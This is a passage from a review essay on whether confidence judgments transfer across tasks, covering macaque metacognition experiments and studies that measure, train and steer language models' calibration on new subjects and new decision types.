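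All four monkeys had M-ratios above zero on both tasks, so their waiting times were informative about their accuracy in both. Accuracy on the two tasks was correlated across days (r = 0.27), but metacognitive efficiency was not significantly correlated (r = 0.11). The researchers describe macaque metacognition as "highly domain-specific".

The correlations only weakly support that description. They come from 80 pairs of daily scores, 20 from each of four monkeys, so they show little about differences between individuals. Even if the 80 pairs were independent, the 95% intervals would be about 0.05 to 0.46 for accuracy and −0.11 to 0.33 for efficiency, which overlap a lot. Each monkey also finished one task before starting the other, so the paired scores came from different periods. The researchers' other evidence is somewhat stronger. Over the 20 days, efficiency scores were more alike for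 different monkeys on the same task than for the same monkey on different tasks.

The monkeys may still have transferred their way of expressing confidence. They learned to keep a hand on the screen in a simple choice between a white and a yellow rectangle before doing the same in the memory and perception tasks. Their efficiency was no higher in the last ten days of testing than in the first ten, which is evidence against slow learning. But they received rewards throughout, and an average over ten days could hide quick learning on the first day.

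The researchers also gave two of the monkeys magnetic pulses over part of the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, on the upper outer side of the frontal lobe. A pulse 100 milliseconds after the pictures appeared made waiting times less informative without changing accuracy, but a pulse 100 milliseconds after the decision did not have this effect. This experiment used only the perception task, so it can't show whether the same disruption would also affect confidence about memory. Kwok, Cai and Buckley (2019), in *Mnemonic Introspection in Macaques Is Dependent on Superior Dorsolateral Prefrontal Cortex*, found that damage to a nearby area impaired macaques' introspection about memory, while damage to the orbitofrontal cortex did not. Together, these findings suggest that one part of the prefrontal cortex may support confidence about both perception and memory, though perhaps through different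 neurons.

### A signal the brain may not use

A decoder can find information that the brain never uses to judge its decisions. Confidence correlates with attention, effort, expected reward and many other things that affect activity across much of the brain. In *Behavior can be decoded across the cortex when individual differences are considered*, researchers could decode confidence from 99.5% of brain regions in at least one person, and still from 26.5% after strict correction for the number of tests. These regions probably don't all help to produce confidence.

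Decoding and lesion studies of the right prefrontal cortex suggest different conclusions. Morales, Lau and Fleming decoded confidence about memory there at least as well as confidence about perception (64% compared with 59%). Yet Fleming and colleagues found normal metacognition for memory in patients whose damage was mostly in the right anterior prefrontal cortex. Perhaps the brain doesn't need that region's signal for memory confidence, or other regions can replace it. The damage may also have spared the exact area, or seven patients may have been too few to reveal a modest loss.

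The transfer criterion doesn't require every confidence signal to be general, so a mixture of shared and task-specific signals can meet it. A common currency isn't enough by itself, because someone who feels unsure without knowing what about can't tell which task to go back to. Morales, Lau and Fleming suggest that the prefrontal cortex may add information about the task to a general signal. Their data would also fit the reverse order, in which the brain first estimates confidence for the current task and then passes that estimate to a more general system.

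But a shared signal helps a person meet the transfer criterion only if it guides their confidence in the new task. A decoder that works across tasks shows that the experimenter's weights carry over, but the brain might still have to learn how to use the signal in each task. The people in these experiments had also practiced the tasks. A more direct test would apply a decoder trained on familiar tasks to someone's first attempts at an unfamiliar one. It would then disrupt the shared signal and check whether their confidence in the new task became less informative.

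## Testing language models on unfamiliar subjects

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic trained language models to predict whether they would answer a question correctly. This ability transferred only partly to new tasks, where the models' predictions no longer matched their accuracy well.

A strict transfer test is easier to run on a language model than on a person or a monkey, but experimenters still have to decide where to read the model's confidence from and what counts as an unfamiliar topic.

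### Three places to read confidence from

For an answer of L tokens, researchers often combine the model's probabilities for the tokens by taking their geometric mean:

confidence = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_L)^(1/L)

If the three tokens of an answer have probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the confidence is their geometric mean, 0.71. A low value can mean that the answer is doubtful or that it can be worded naturally in several ways. Cacioli therefore calls this a measure of fluency rather than a purely metacognitive signal.

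Researchers can also ask the same question repeatedly and count how often the answers agree. If a model first says that Shakespeare was born in 1564, and seven of nine further attempts give the same year, its confidence is 7/9, or 0.78. A model that keeps repeating the same mistake will look confident by this measure. The method is also slow. Ni, Bi and colleagues (2026) found in *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* that ten answers took 3.2 seconds per question, compared with 0.37 seconds for one.

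Asking the model to state its confidence as a number is simplest, but the numbers are coarse. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan et al., 2026) found that 91% of the figures that chat models stated on one test were multiples of 5%, compared with 61% for reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. Written reasoning causes a different problem for token probabilities, because once a model has written "the answer should be C", the probability of C will be high whether or not C is right.

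Ni and colleagues compared these sources on Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba that they had trained further on math problems. They tested it on five sets of math problems and five sets of factual questions. The table also includes the probability that the model gives to "true" when asked whether its own answer is true.

| Source of confidence | ECE, math | ECE, facts | AUROC, math | AUROC, facts |
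|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.17 | 0.56 | 0.84 | 0.72 |
| Probability of "true" | 0.34 | 0.53 | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| Agreement among ten answers | 0.13 | 0.32 | 0.90 | 0.74 |
| Stated number | 0.34 | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.61 |

All four sources were still informative on factual questions, though less so than on math. Part of the drop in AUROC may only reflect that the factual questions were harder. ECE rose because confidence changed little between subjects. The model's average stated confidence was 97% on math and 91% on facts, while its accuracy fell from 60% to 31%.

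*Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (Zollo, Wang and Zemel, 2026) reports a larger comparison in which agreement also ranked answers best. Across 36 combinations of model and question set, the average AUROC was 0.84 for agreement among 100 answers, 0.66 for token probabilities and 0.64 for stated numbers.

### What counts as unfamiliar

Companies train language models on much of the public web, so it is hard to find a subject that the training data doesn't cover. Writing new questions doesn't solve the problem. In LifeEval, a test by Michael and colleagues, a model predicts the age at which someone will die, given the person's sex and an age they have already reached. The model also states the chance that its guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. The questions were new, but the researchers calculated the right probabilities from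 public US life tables, which a model may have seen in training.

Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, then checked the reasoning behind all 8,261 responses for signs of the tables. It found strong evidence that the tested model had used specific figures from the tables in 22% of responses and weak evidence in another 27%. The share with strong evidence was about 71% for DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro and zero for GPT-4o. The real shares may be higher, because the check could only detect use of the tables when a model's reasoning revealed it.

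Researchers usually settle for subjects that were left out of the confidence training, for example by teaching a model to state its confidence only on math problems and then testing it on history. This doesn't show what would happen with a subject the model had never read about, and it is hard to do with commercial models because their makers seldom publish full details of the training.

### Hard questions and easy ones

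Michael and colleagues tested the stated confidence of 11 models from 2024 and 2025 without further training. On average, the models' confidence was 88% and their accuracy was 79%, but the gap depended on difficulty. On LifeEval, their stated confidence of being within one year was 34%, when the true chance was about 10%. For guesses within 20 years, their confidence was 81%, when the true chance was 92%. The true chance rose by 82 percentage points and the models' confidence by only 46, so they were overconfident on the hardest questions and underconfident on the easiest.

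Psychologists have long observed this effect in people and call it the hard–easy effect. Michael and colleagues explain it by treating confidence as a noisy signal of accuracy. In their account, difficulty changes accuracy directly, and confidence only partly follows.

The next table compares GPT-4o, a chat model, with the reasoning model o3 on four other tests.

| Test | GPT-4o: right | GPT-4o: confidence | GPT-4o: ECE | o3: right | o3: confidence | o3: ECE |
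|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles (law school admission test) | 36% | 86% | 0.50 | 97% | 82% | 0.15 |
| True-or-false trivia | 85% | 93% | 0.08 | 86% | 83% | 0.04 |
| Reading passages (SAT) | 93% | 79% | 0.15 | 98% | 76% | 0.22 |
| Science trivia | 97% | 92% | 0.05 | 98% | 83% | 0.15 |

The logic puzzles were hard for GPT-4o and easy for o3, so GPT-4o was overconfident on them and o3 was underconfident. GPT-4o was also more confident in its logic answers than in its reading answers, although it got 36% of the logic questions right and 93% of the reading questions. Its confidence was therefore a poor way to compare its accuracy across subjects, at least between these two tests, and no single rescaling of its confidence could fix that.

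These figures measure only the level of confidence, so GPT-4o could still have been less sure of its wrong logic answers than of its right ones.

### Medicine, science and pop culture

Medicine is a good field in which to look for failures, because models do well on its exams and mistakes can harm patients. Griot, Hemptinne and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models lack essential metacognition for reliable medical reasoning*, found that models with expert-level exam scores had significant trouble recognizing the limits of their knowledge. The models also had difficulty adjusting their confidence, and often failed to notice when a question lacked the information needed to answer it.

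*Medical LLM Metacognition Is Multidimensional* (2026) objects that metacognition consists of several abilities and that a model can have some without others. It reanalyzes the same 1,373 questions with two newer OpenAI models, scoring separately how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, whether the model detects that the right option is missing, and whether it recognizes a question that can't be answered. The distinction matters for transfer because a model could be more confident in its right answers than its wrong ones on ordinary questions and still pick an option when all the options are wrong. A poor result in medicine counts as a failure of transfer only if the same model's confidence does better on another subject.

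Cacioli's study of four small open models scored the same token-based confidence on different subjects within one trivia set, so its results can be compared across subjects. The scores, taken from the corrected version of the paper, are normalized information, where 0 means that confidence gives no information about whether an answer is right.

| Subject | Llama-3 8B, chat version | Llama-3 8B, base version | Mistral 7B | Gemma-2 9B |
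|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pop culture and entertainment | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Sports | 0.35 | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| Arts and literature | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| History and politics | 0.24 | 0.30 | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| Geography | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| Science and technology | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.15 | 0.08 |

Science and technology was the weakest subject for every model. Gemma-2's confidence was more than three times as informative about pop culture as about science, while the Llama-3 base model varied much less. The Llama-3 base model scored 0.30 overall, and its accuracy rose by 26 percentage points when it answered only the half of the questions it was most confident about. Gemma-2 scored 0.15 overall and gained 17 points.

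All four models also scored lower on Natural Questions, another set of short factual questions, than on the trivia. The Llama-3 base model fell from 0.30 to 0.15.

The models' confidence was somewhat informative in every subject, but much more so in some than in others. Some of this variation may come from marking errors. Human judges found that even the corrected automatic marker was mistaken in 18% of its rejections, and the error rate differed between models. If it also differed between subjects, it would distort the comparison between them. When Liu and colleagues reviewed the field in July 2026, they knew of no other evidence on whether a model's metacognitive performance is consistent across domains, and no work on whether it depends on the same mechanism in every domain.

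A second study, *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery* (Cacioli, 2026), tested larger models on more varied tasks. Twenty models answered 524 questions in six groups, and on five of the groups they could keep or withdraw each answer after giving it. A model that monitors itself should withdraw a larger share of its wrong answers than of its right ones. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the difference between these shares was 8 percentage points on a task about learning invented words and 93 points on one about judging magnitudes.

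That contrast rests on only two errors, because Sonnet got 97.7% of the 88 magnitude questions right. It would get a difference of 93 points by withdrawing both wrong answers and 6 of its 86 right ones. DeepSeek-R1 withdrew over 90% of its answers on each of the five groups, although nearly all of them were right, much like Brown's monkey that kept declining everything. Five other models kept at least 95% of their answers whether they were right or wrong. It is hard to tell from their choices how well their confidence ranks the answers.

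### Training confidence on math and testing it on facts

Researchers can test the criterion more directly by training a model's confidence on one subject and then changing the subject. Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026), in *CALIBER*, did this with two models, one with 7 billion adjustable parameters and one with 30 billion. Each model stated its confidence before it started reasoning and again after it had answered. The researchers trained the models on 30,000 math problems by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries each problem several times and training strengthens the attempts that earn more reward. Besides rewarding right answers, they rewarded each confidence figure c according to a target t:

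reward = 1 − (c − t)²

For the confidence before reasoning, t was the share of the model's attempts at that problem that succeeded. For the confidence after answering, t was 1 if that answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. This encourages a model to report its confidence honestly. A model that is right 70% of the time scores 0.79 on average by reporting 0.7 and only 0.70 by always reporting 1.

The researchers used math results to choose which version of each model to test, then kept that version unchanged for three other tests. GPQA has 198 difficult multiple-choice science questions, TriviaQA has trivia questions, and SimpleQA has short factual questions that these models nearly always get wrong. The table compares the confidence each model stated after answering with the confidence the same model stated before its confidence training.

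| Model and test | Accuracy | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, math | 78% | 0.208 | 0.028 | 0.644 | 0.806 |
| 7B, GPQA | 38% | 0.419 | 0.093 | 0.584 | 0.585 |
| 7B, TriviaQA | 63% | 0.276 | 0.082 | 0.763 | 0.809 |
| 7B, SimpleQA | 5% | 0.720 | 0.296 | 0.592 | 0.669 |
| 30B, math | 82% | 0.137 | 0.022 | 0.609 | 0.797 |
| 30B, GPQA | 58% | 0.248 | 0.025 | 0.626 | 0.731 |
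| 30B, TriviaQA | 57% | 0.298 | 0.111 | 0.597 | 0.857 |
| 30B, SimpleQA | 5% | 0.887 | 0.399 | 0.583 | 0.673 |

ECE fell on every test, including the three outside math, but the AUROC results were mixed. Training on math raised the larger model's AUROC on trivia from 0.597 to 0.857, which is strong evidence of transfer. On GPQA, however, the smaller model's ECE fell by more than three quarters while its AUROC stayed at about 0.58. Its confidence had fallen to a sensible level but was still barely better than chance at identifying the right answers. Steyvers and colleagues found the opposite on common misconceptions, where fine-tuning improved AUROC but worsened ECE.

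The baseline uses a test's average accuracy as its confidence on every question. If a model gets a share p of the answers right, the baseline has a Brier score of p(1 − p). On GPQA this is 0.24 for the smaller model, which scored slightly worse at 0.25, while the larger model beat the baseline. Both models beat it on TriviaQA, but on SimpleQA the baseline scores 0.05, far better than either model (0.16 and 0.21). The baseline has an unfair advantage, since it uses the average accuracy on a test that the models had never seen.

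Finlay and colleagues also trained models with simpler methods. In one, the model gave its confidence only after answering, and that confidence was trained on the model's success rate across attempts. On the tests outside math, this method matched or beat CALIBER's AUROC in five of six comparisons, but its ECE was higher in all six. CALIBER's main advantage on new subjects was therefore that its confidence was closer to its actual accuracy.

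The two confidence figures are also relevant to whether a model judges the question or its own attempt. Outside math, the smaller model's confidence rose by an average of 5 points from the first figure to the second when its answer was right, and fell by 4 points when it was wrong. So working through the problem gave it some information about its answer. But the right and wrong answers were to different questions, and the change may partly reflect the model discovering, as it reasoned, how hard a question was.

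### A separate network for confidence

Training a model to state its confidence can make it worse at the task. In math tests by Ni and colleagues, two such methods, RLCR and DCPO, left accuracy 10 and 5 points lower, respectively, than training on the task alone. Their method, CoCal, leaves the language model's task training unchanged and gets the confidence from a small separate probe network trained on the same math attempts.

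Two versions of the companion were trained and then applied to five sets of factual questions without further training. The version trained on right-or-wrong labels had an AUROC of 0.896 on math and 0.726 on factual questions. The version trained on graded labels had an ECE of 0.103 on math and 0.104 on factual questions. From math to factual questions, RLCR's ECE rose from 0.105 to 0.354 and its AUROC fell from 0.857 to 0.666. DCPO did worse on both measures in both subjects.

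The nearly unchanged ECE is impressive because accuracy had halved and the companion had never seen a factual answer. On three of the factual sets, the companion's average confidence was 35%, 44% and 33%, and the model's accuracy was 32%, 57% and 34%. But the graded labels push confidence down, because a right answer gets the share of attempts at that question that succeeded and a wrong answer gets 0. If the model solves a problem in half of its attempts, the labels average 0.25. This bias hurts calibration on easy questions and helps on hard ones, where most methods are overconfident. The plain version has no such bias, and its ECE on the same three sets was 0.07, 0.13 and 0.04, so the bias can't explain most of the result.

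The companion ranked factual answers about as well as methods that need no confidence training. Its AUROC was 0.726, compared with 0.717 for token probabilities and 0.739 for agreement among ten answers. As with CALIBER, most of the benefit on a new subject was in the level of confidence.

Ni and colleagues also trained an identical network after the language model had finished learning, using fresh answers to the same math problems. On factual questions, its ECE was 0.176 and its AUROC 0.667, both worse than the companion's. The companion had learned from all of training, including early stages when the model made more mistakes. Ni and colleagues think this broader experience may have helped it generalize. Brown suggested something similar about her monkeys, which transferred their opt-out response better after practicing it on several tasks.

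The companion is separate from the language model, so it doesn't improve the model's stated confidence. If the companion's confidence passes a transfer test, the two networks pass together as one system.

### Learning confidence from agreement

CoCal and CALIBER both need a person or program to mark the training answers. Zollo and colleagues' method, BASC, uses agreement instead. A model answers each training question twice, and BASC records only whether the two answers match. A single match is weak evidence about one question, so BASC pools questions with similar raw scores, which come from the model's activations. If 40 questions have a raw score near 0.7 and the two answers match on 24 of them, BASC turns a raw score of 0.7 into a confidence of 24/40, or 60%. After training, it needs only one answer per question.

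The tests covered transfer across languages, for example training on Romance languages and testing on others, and across different sets of math problems and factual questions. The table shows the average ECE when the training and test data differed.

| What changed | Token probabilities | Stated number | BASC | Agreement among 100 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language of the math problems | 0.135 | 0.175 | 0.076 | 0.045 |
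| Set of math problems | 0.101 | 0.135 | 0.095 | 0.035 |
| Set of factual questions | 0.290 | 0.398 | 0.157 | 0.141 |

BASC beat the other methods that need only one answer, or one answer and a stated number, but it still did worse when the data changed. Without a shift, its ECE was 0.046 on math and 0.119 on factual questions. A simpler version that corrected the token probabilities directly had the lowest ECE of the unsupervised methods without a shift, but when the math set changed, its ECE was 0.140, worse than the 0.101 of the uncorrected probabilities. The relationship between token probability and agreement seems to differ from one set of problems to another.

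The comparison of shifts uses ECE and the Brier score, which don't show directly whether confidence still ranks correct answers above incorrect ones. Even without a shift, BASC's AUROC was only 0.685, compared with 0.836 for agreement among 100 answers. BASC will also learn to be confident about mistakes that the model makes consistently, a weakness it inherits from agreement.

A hospital with thousands of unmarked questions could avoid the shift by training BASC on them. This may be more useful than relying on transfer, but it would count as retraining, so a good result wouldn't satisfy the criterion.

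### What the newest models do when they don't know

The language models in these experiments are mostly small, and several of the larger ones are already old. For the leading models of late 2026, evidence about confidence comes mainly from public benchmarks such as Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, which has 6,000 factual questions in six subject areas. An AI system wrote the questions from academic and industry sources. Most tests don't penalize wrong answers, but the main score on this one does, so a model does better to admit that it doesn't know than to guess. When Artificial Analysis (2025) introduced the test, all but three models were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one on its difficult questions. A year later, Artificial Analysis listed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 as answering 67% correctly.

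The firm also measures how often a model guesses, rather than declining to answer, on the questions it fails to answer correctly. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) gave a rate of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) gave a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort.

The difference doesn't show that Argon's confidence is more informative, because the rate also depends on how sure a model has to be before it answers. A model could reach a rate of zero by declining every question. The lowest rate Artificial Analysis listed, 1%, belongs to MiniCPM5-1B, which has only about a billion parameters.

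A single factual test does not measure transfer either. Its six areas differ in content, but the task is always to recall a fact or decline to answer, and companies may well have trained their models on that choice. Argon might decline to answer questions about obscure facts but still guess on a logic puzzle.

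## Testing language models on new ways of using confidence

A language model's confidence can carry over to a new subject but still fail when the model has to use it in a new way. A model that has learned to give sensible percentages for its confidence in answers about history and medicine may be no better than before at picking which of two questions to attempt, or at deciding whether to answer at all. If the model used a single estimate for all these judgments, training that improved the estimate for one should improve the others.

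### Rating one answer and choosing between two questions

Steyvers and colleagues tested this with GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, and Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta. In the rating task, the model answered a question and gave its confidence as a number. In the comparing task, it received two questions, chose which one it was more likely to get right, and then answered both. The forced-choice experiments on people were similar, except that people compared two decisions they had already made.

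For the rating task, the model trained on the accuracy targets described earlier, which came from agreement among ten answers. For the comparison task, the target was the question whose ten answers agreed more. If nine answers matched for one question and five matched for the other, the target was the first question.

The training questions came from MMLU-Pro (college-level questions, mostly with ten options), GSM8K and TriviaQA. The researchers trained some copies of each model to rate, some to compare and some to do both. They then tested the copies on three datasets not used in training: TruthfulQA, LegalBench (legal questions) and MetaMedQA (clinical cases).

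The table gives plain averages over the three new sets. For comparing, "picks the right one" is calculated only from pairs in which the model got one question right and the other wrong. "Picks the consistent one" is the share of pairs in which it chose the question with more agreement. Chance is 0.5 for both.

| Model and measure | Before training | Trained to rate | Trained to compare | Trained on both |
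|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini, rating: AUROC | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.74 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, rating: ECE | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, comparing: picks the right one | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, comparing: picks the consistent one | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| Llama, rating: AUROC | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Llama, rating: ECE | 0.23 | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
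| Llama, comparing: picks the right one | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| Llama, comparing: picks the consistent one | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.69 | 0.66 |

Confidence rating did carry over to new subjects. GPT-4.1-mini's AUROC rose by 0.05 (95% interval 0.02 to 0.07), and its ECE fell by 0.03, with an interval that just reaches zero. These gains were much smaller than on new questions from the training subjects, where AUROC rose by 0.17 and ECE fell by 0.57.

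The ability to compare also carried over to new subjects, but only with varied training. When GPT-4.1-mini learned to compare on only one of the three training sets, it got worse at picking the right question in four of the six tests on the other two. For example, training on math lowered its score on trivia from 0.78 to 0.69.

### Better ranking and a worse level on common misconceptions

The ECE averages don't show the problem on TruthfulQA described earlier, where learning to rate improved GPT-4.1-mini's ranking but worsened its calibration. The normalized information in its confidence also rose there, from 0.08 to 0.19, so only the level of its confidence became less accurate.

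The mix of training questions probably explains the worse calibration. A model often gives the same answer all ten times it is asked a question, so the researchers discarded many of those questions to get an even spread of agreement among answers. This left mostly hard questions for training. The model got 21% to 49% right on the test questions from the three training sets, but 81% on TruthfulQA. A model that learns confidence from questions it usually gets wrong is likely to be underconfident on questions it usually gets right.

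The number of answer options also matters. The researchers mention that on MMLU-Pro, agreement of eight out of ten might correspond to only 35% accuracy. TruthfulQA has two options, so random guessing gets about half the questions right.

Llama's calibration also got worse, with ECE rising from 0.08 to 0.18, but its AUROC hardly changed (0.66 to 0.67). Only GPT-4.1-mini improved at ranking while its calibration got worse. In medicine, however, Llama improved on both measures, with AUROC rising from 0.54 to 0.71 and ECE falling from 0.27 to 0.09.

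### Training on one judgment did little for the other

Learning to compare questions didn't help either model rate its confidence. Calibration unsurprisingly stayed poor, since a model that only picks between two questions never practices giving numbers. The AUROC result is more informative because comparing should teach a model to rank its answers, yet GPT-4.1-mini's AUROC fell slightly and Llama's stayed at 0.60.

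In the other direction, from rating confidence to picking questions, the result is a little less clear than the summary by Steyvers and colleagues suggests. They report that after learning to rate, GPT-4.1-mini was no better at picking the question it would get right, with an average change of 0.00 and an interval from −0.02 to 0.03. But on the three new sets, its score rose from 0.66 to 0.74 in medicine and from 0.70 to 0.74 in law, and fell from 0.47 to 0.44 on misconceptions, an average gain of about 0.03. These figures are noisy because only pairs with one right and one wrong answer count. The model got slightly worse on the other measure, agreement, and Llama improved on neither measure.

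Training on both tasks helped more widely. It gave GPT-4.1-mini the best average on all four measures. It also gave Llama the best ratings, but Llama was somewhat worse at comparing than when it was trained on comparing alone (0.66 versus 0.69 for picking the consistent question). The gains are hard to interpret, because the copies trained on both tasks saw the same questions in two forms and may simply have learned more from the extra examples.

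### Does confidence decide whether a model answers?

A model can also use its confidence to decline a question. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) studied this by giving GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek and Qwen 1,000 factual questions with four options each. The models first answered every question, and the researchers recorded the models' confidence from the token probabilities. Then the models saw the questions again with a fifth option, to decline.

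GPT-4o declined 57% of the questions, and its accuracy on the rest was 69%, up from 64% when it had to answer everything. Its first-round confidence predicted which questions it declined about ten times as strongly as question difficulty did. The model was equally likely to answer or decline when its confidence was about 77%.

To test whether confidence causes the choice to answer or decline, the researchers used steering, which means adding a fixed pattern to a model's internal activations. They subtracted Gemma 3's average activations on 25 questions where it was not confident from its average on 25 where it was, then added or subtracted the difference on new questions. Gemma declined 28% of questions without steering, 66.5% with the strongest push towards low confidence, and 7% with the strongest push towards high confidence.

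The effect is large, but the way the researchers built the pattern weakens the case that it is a confidence signal. They defined "confident" by how far the probability of the model's best answer exceeded the probability of declining, in a round where the model could already decline. The pattern may therefore partly represent the model's tendency to decline. The researchers also tested the pattern on the same task they built it from, so the result doesn't show a signal from one use guiding another.

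The last round comes closer to a test of transfer, because the use changed while the questions stayed the same. The researchers told the models to decline whenever their confidence was below some threshold, which they varied from 0% to 100%. All four models declined more as the threshold rose, though not at the right point. For GPT-4o, the threshold T at which it was equally likely to answer or decline was roughly:

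T = 1.8 × confidence − 98

A model that followed the instruction exactly would switch from answering to declining when the threshold passed its confidence. But at 80% confidence, GPT-4o declined half the time when the threshold was only 46%. Gemma 3 hardly declined at all under the original instruction. The researchers had to write 20 rewordings and keep the one that worked best, so Gemma 3's use of confidence depended heavily on the wording of the instruction.

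### Stated confidence and the willingness to commit

Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, separated the two uses of confidence more. Eight models answered questions and stated their confidence without knowing that a decision would follow. Each model then saw its own answer again and chose whether to show it to a user or replace it with "I don't know".

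Stated confidence did carry over to this decision. Its AUROC was on average 0.16 higher for predicting the decision than for predicting whether the answer was right. Confidence from token probabilities predicted both about equally well.

The gap could arise simply because a model withholds every answer below some level of confidence. Its confidence would then predict its choices very well, even if it were only a rough guide to correctness. To test this, Kumaran removed from stated confidence everything that the token probabilities could account for. If stated confidence were only a noisy estimate of correctness, the remainder should be noise and predict nothing. In the four models that answer without reasoning first, the remainder still predicted the decision (a median AUROC of 0.64) but not correctness (0.49).

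Steering gave a similar result in Gemma 4. Kumaran found the pattern that separates high from low stated confidence, removed the part it shared with the token-based signal, and added the rest while the model was deciding whether to answer. Steering towards low confidence made the model withhold more answers. A pattern taken from stated confidence therefore changed a different use of confidence, which the earlier steering experiment didn't show.

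This result only partly meets the transfer criterion, which requires a signal to affect the new decision and also stay informative about errors. The part of stated confidence that most clearly affected the decision was almost unrelated to whether the answers were correct. The models withheld wrong answers more often than right ones in every test, but among the four models without reasoning the difference was only 3 to 22 percentage points.

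The main weakness is that the analysis treats token probabilities as a stand-in for all of a model's evidence about correctness. This assumption is reasonable for models that answer immediately but poor for models that reason first, whose stated confidence predicted correctness better than token probabilities did in four of seven comparisons.

### Raising the penalty for mistakes

A good confidence estimate should also let a model adapt when the stakes change. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave models one point for a right answer, nothing for declining to answer, and a penalty of λ points for a wrong answer. By the betting rule given earlier, a model should answer only when its confidence is at least λ / (1 + λ). This threshold is 50% for a penalty of 1, about 91% for a penalty of 10, and about 99% for a penalty of 100.

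The models barely adjusted to the penalty. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many fields, they kept answering nearly every question as the penalty rose to 100. Their stated confidence didn't change with the penalty either, so they were failing to use it when deciding whether to answer. Telling them explicitly to do so made almost no difference.

The researchers then applied the formula to each model's stated confidence to decide which questions it should answer. Averaged over penalties of 10 and above, this raised GPT-5-mini's score from −0.54 to −0.09, and all ten models in the comparison improved. The models had therefore made worse choices than they could have made by applying the formula to their own confidence. But all ten still scored below zero, the score for declining every question. They were so overconfident that even with the right rule they answered too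 many questions incorrectly.

These results may differ from those of the threshold experiment by Kumaran and colleagues because models can follow "decline below 80%" but don't work out the 80% from a description of the stakes. The studies also used different models, questions and instructions, which could explain the difference too. The ten models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may respond better to penalties.

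### Wagers that follow the label

*CogBattery* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gave 54 open models a version of the betting test that is standard for monkeys. Each model judged whether strings of letters followed a hidden grammar and wagered one or two sweets on each judgment. Thirty-seven models made the same wager every time. Of these, 29 always wagered low, including Gemma 3 27B, which got 87% of the judgments right.

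If a wrong answer loses the sweets wagered, the high wager has the better average return whenever the chance of being right is above one half. Always betting high can therefore be sensible, but always betting low is harder to defend for a model that is right 87% of the time.

The models were mostly not weighing risk. In a rerun of 51 of them with the wagers labeled A and B, and then with the labels swapped, 30 chose the same letter at least 90% of the time. Only seven usually switched letters to stay with the same amount. Without the swap, a preference for a letter could easily have looked like caution.

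The same study asked the models to answer two-choice questions in French and rate their confidence. Their ratings had an average AUROC of 0.57, compared with 0.71 for people. Token probabilities had an AUROC of 0.76 in the 41 models where the researchers could compare them with ratings, but the two measures were only weakly correlated within a typical model (0.16). Hou and colleagues measured ratings and wagers on different questions, so they couldn't measure how well a model's wagers agree with its ratings. That correlation also can't be calculated for models that always made the same wager.

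### One signal or several?

Steyvers and colleagues conclude that their models learned rating and comparing as "distinct metacognitive routines" rather than as two expressions of a single signal. Their results could also mean that a model has a single signal but must learn separately how to turn it into each kind of response.

Much of what a model learns from rating training could be how to use the rating scale. Before training, GPT-4.1-mini's ratings clustered on a few values, such as 0.85, 0.90 and 0.95. Afterwards it used 81 different values on the trivia questions. A finer scale breaks ties, which can raise AUROC even if the model has no more information about its errors than before. This improvement would not help the model compare two questions, because that task doesn't use a scale.

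The timing of the two judgments is another reason for caution, because the models rated an answer after writing it but compared two questions before answering either. Kumaran found that Gemma 4's activations at the end of a question, before the answer, contained almost no usable information about whether the answer would be right. Similarly, *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that steering at the first token of the answer did not effectively change the confidence a model later stated. The signal behind a rating may therefore not exist yet when the model compares questions, in which case training it to read that signal wouldn't help.

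The evidence against a single signal is stronger for other pairs of uses. If stated confidence and the choice to withhold an answer both came from one estimate of correctness, the remainder in Kumaran's analysis should have predicted nothing. In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) found that the internal patterns for accuracy and for stated confidence were almost unrelated in small models. They describe this as a failure to read out information the model has, but it could equally mean that stated confidence has a separate source.

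A model probably has several confidence signals that partly overlap. The studies make a single signal for every use unlikely, but steering stated confidence changed a decision, which is evidence against fully separate routines. It is still unclear whether rating and comparing use the same signal, because the training experiment's results could reflect either a missing signal or an untrained response.

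### An experiment that could decide

The experiment should start with a model that has no confidence training and have it answer both questions before comparing them, so that every judgment comes after an answer. The researchers would use only the rating task to find the internal pattern that separates high from low ratings. They would then add this pattern just after one of the two answers and test whether the model became more likely to choose that question, keep that answer and bet on it. As a control, they would add a random pattern of the same size.

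If one signal feeds every response, all of these should move together. If each use has its own signal, only the ratings should change.

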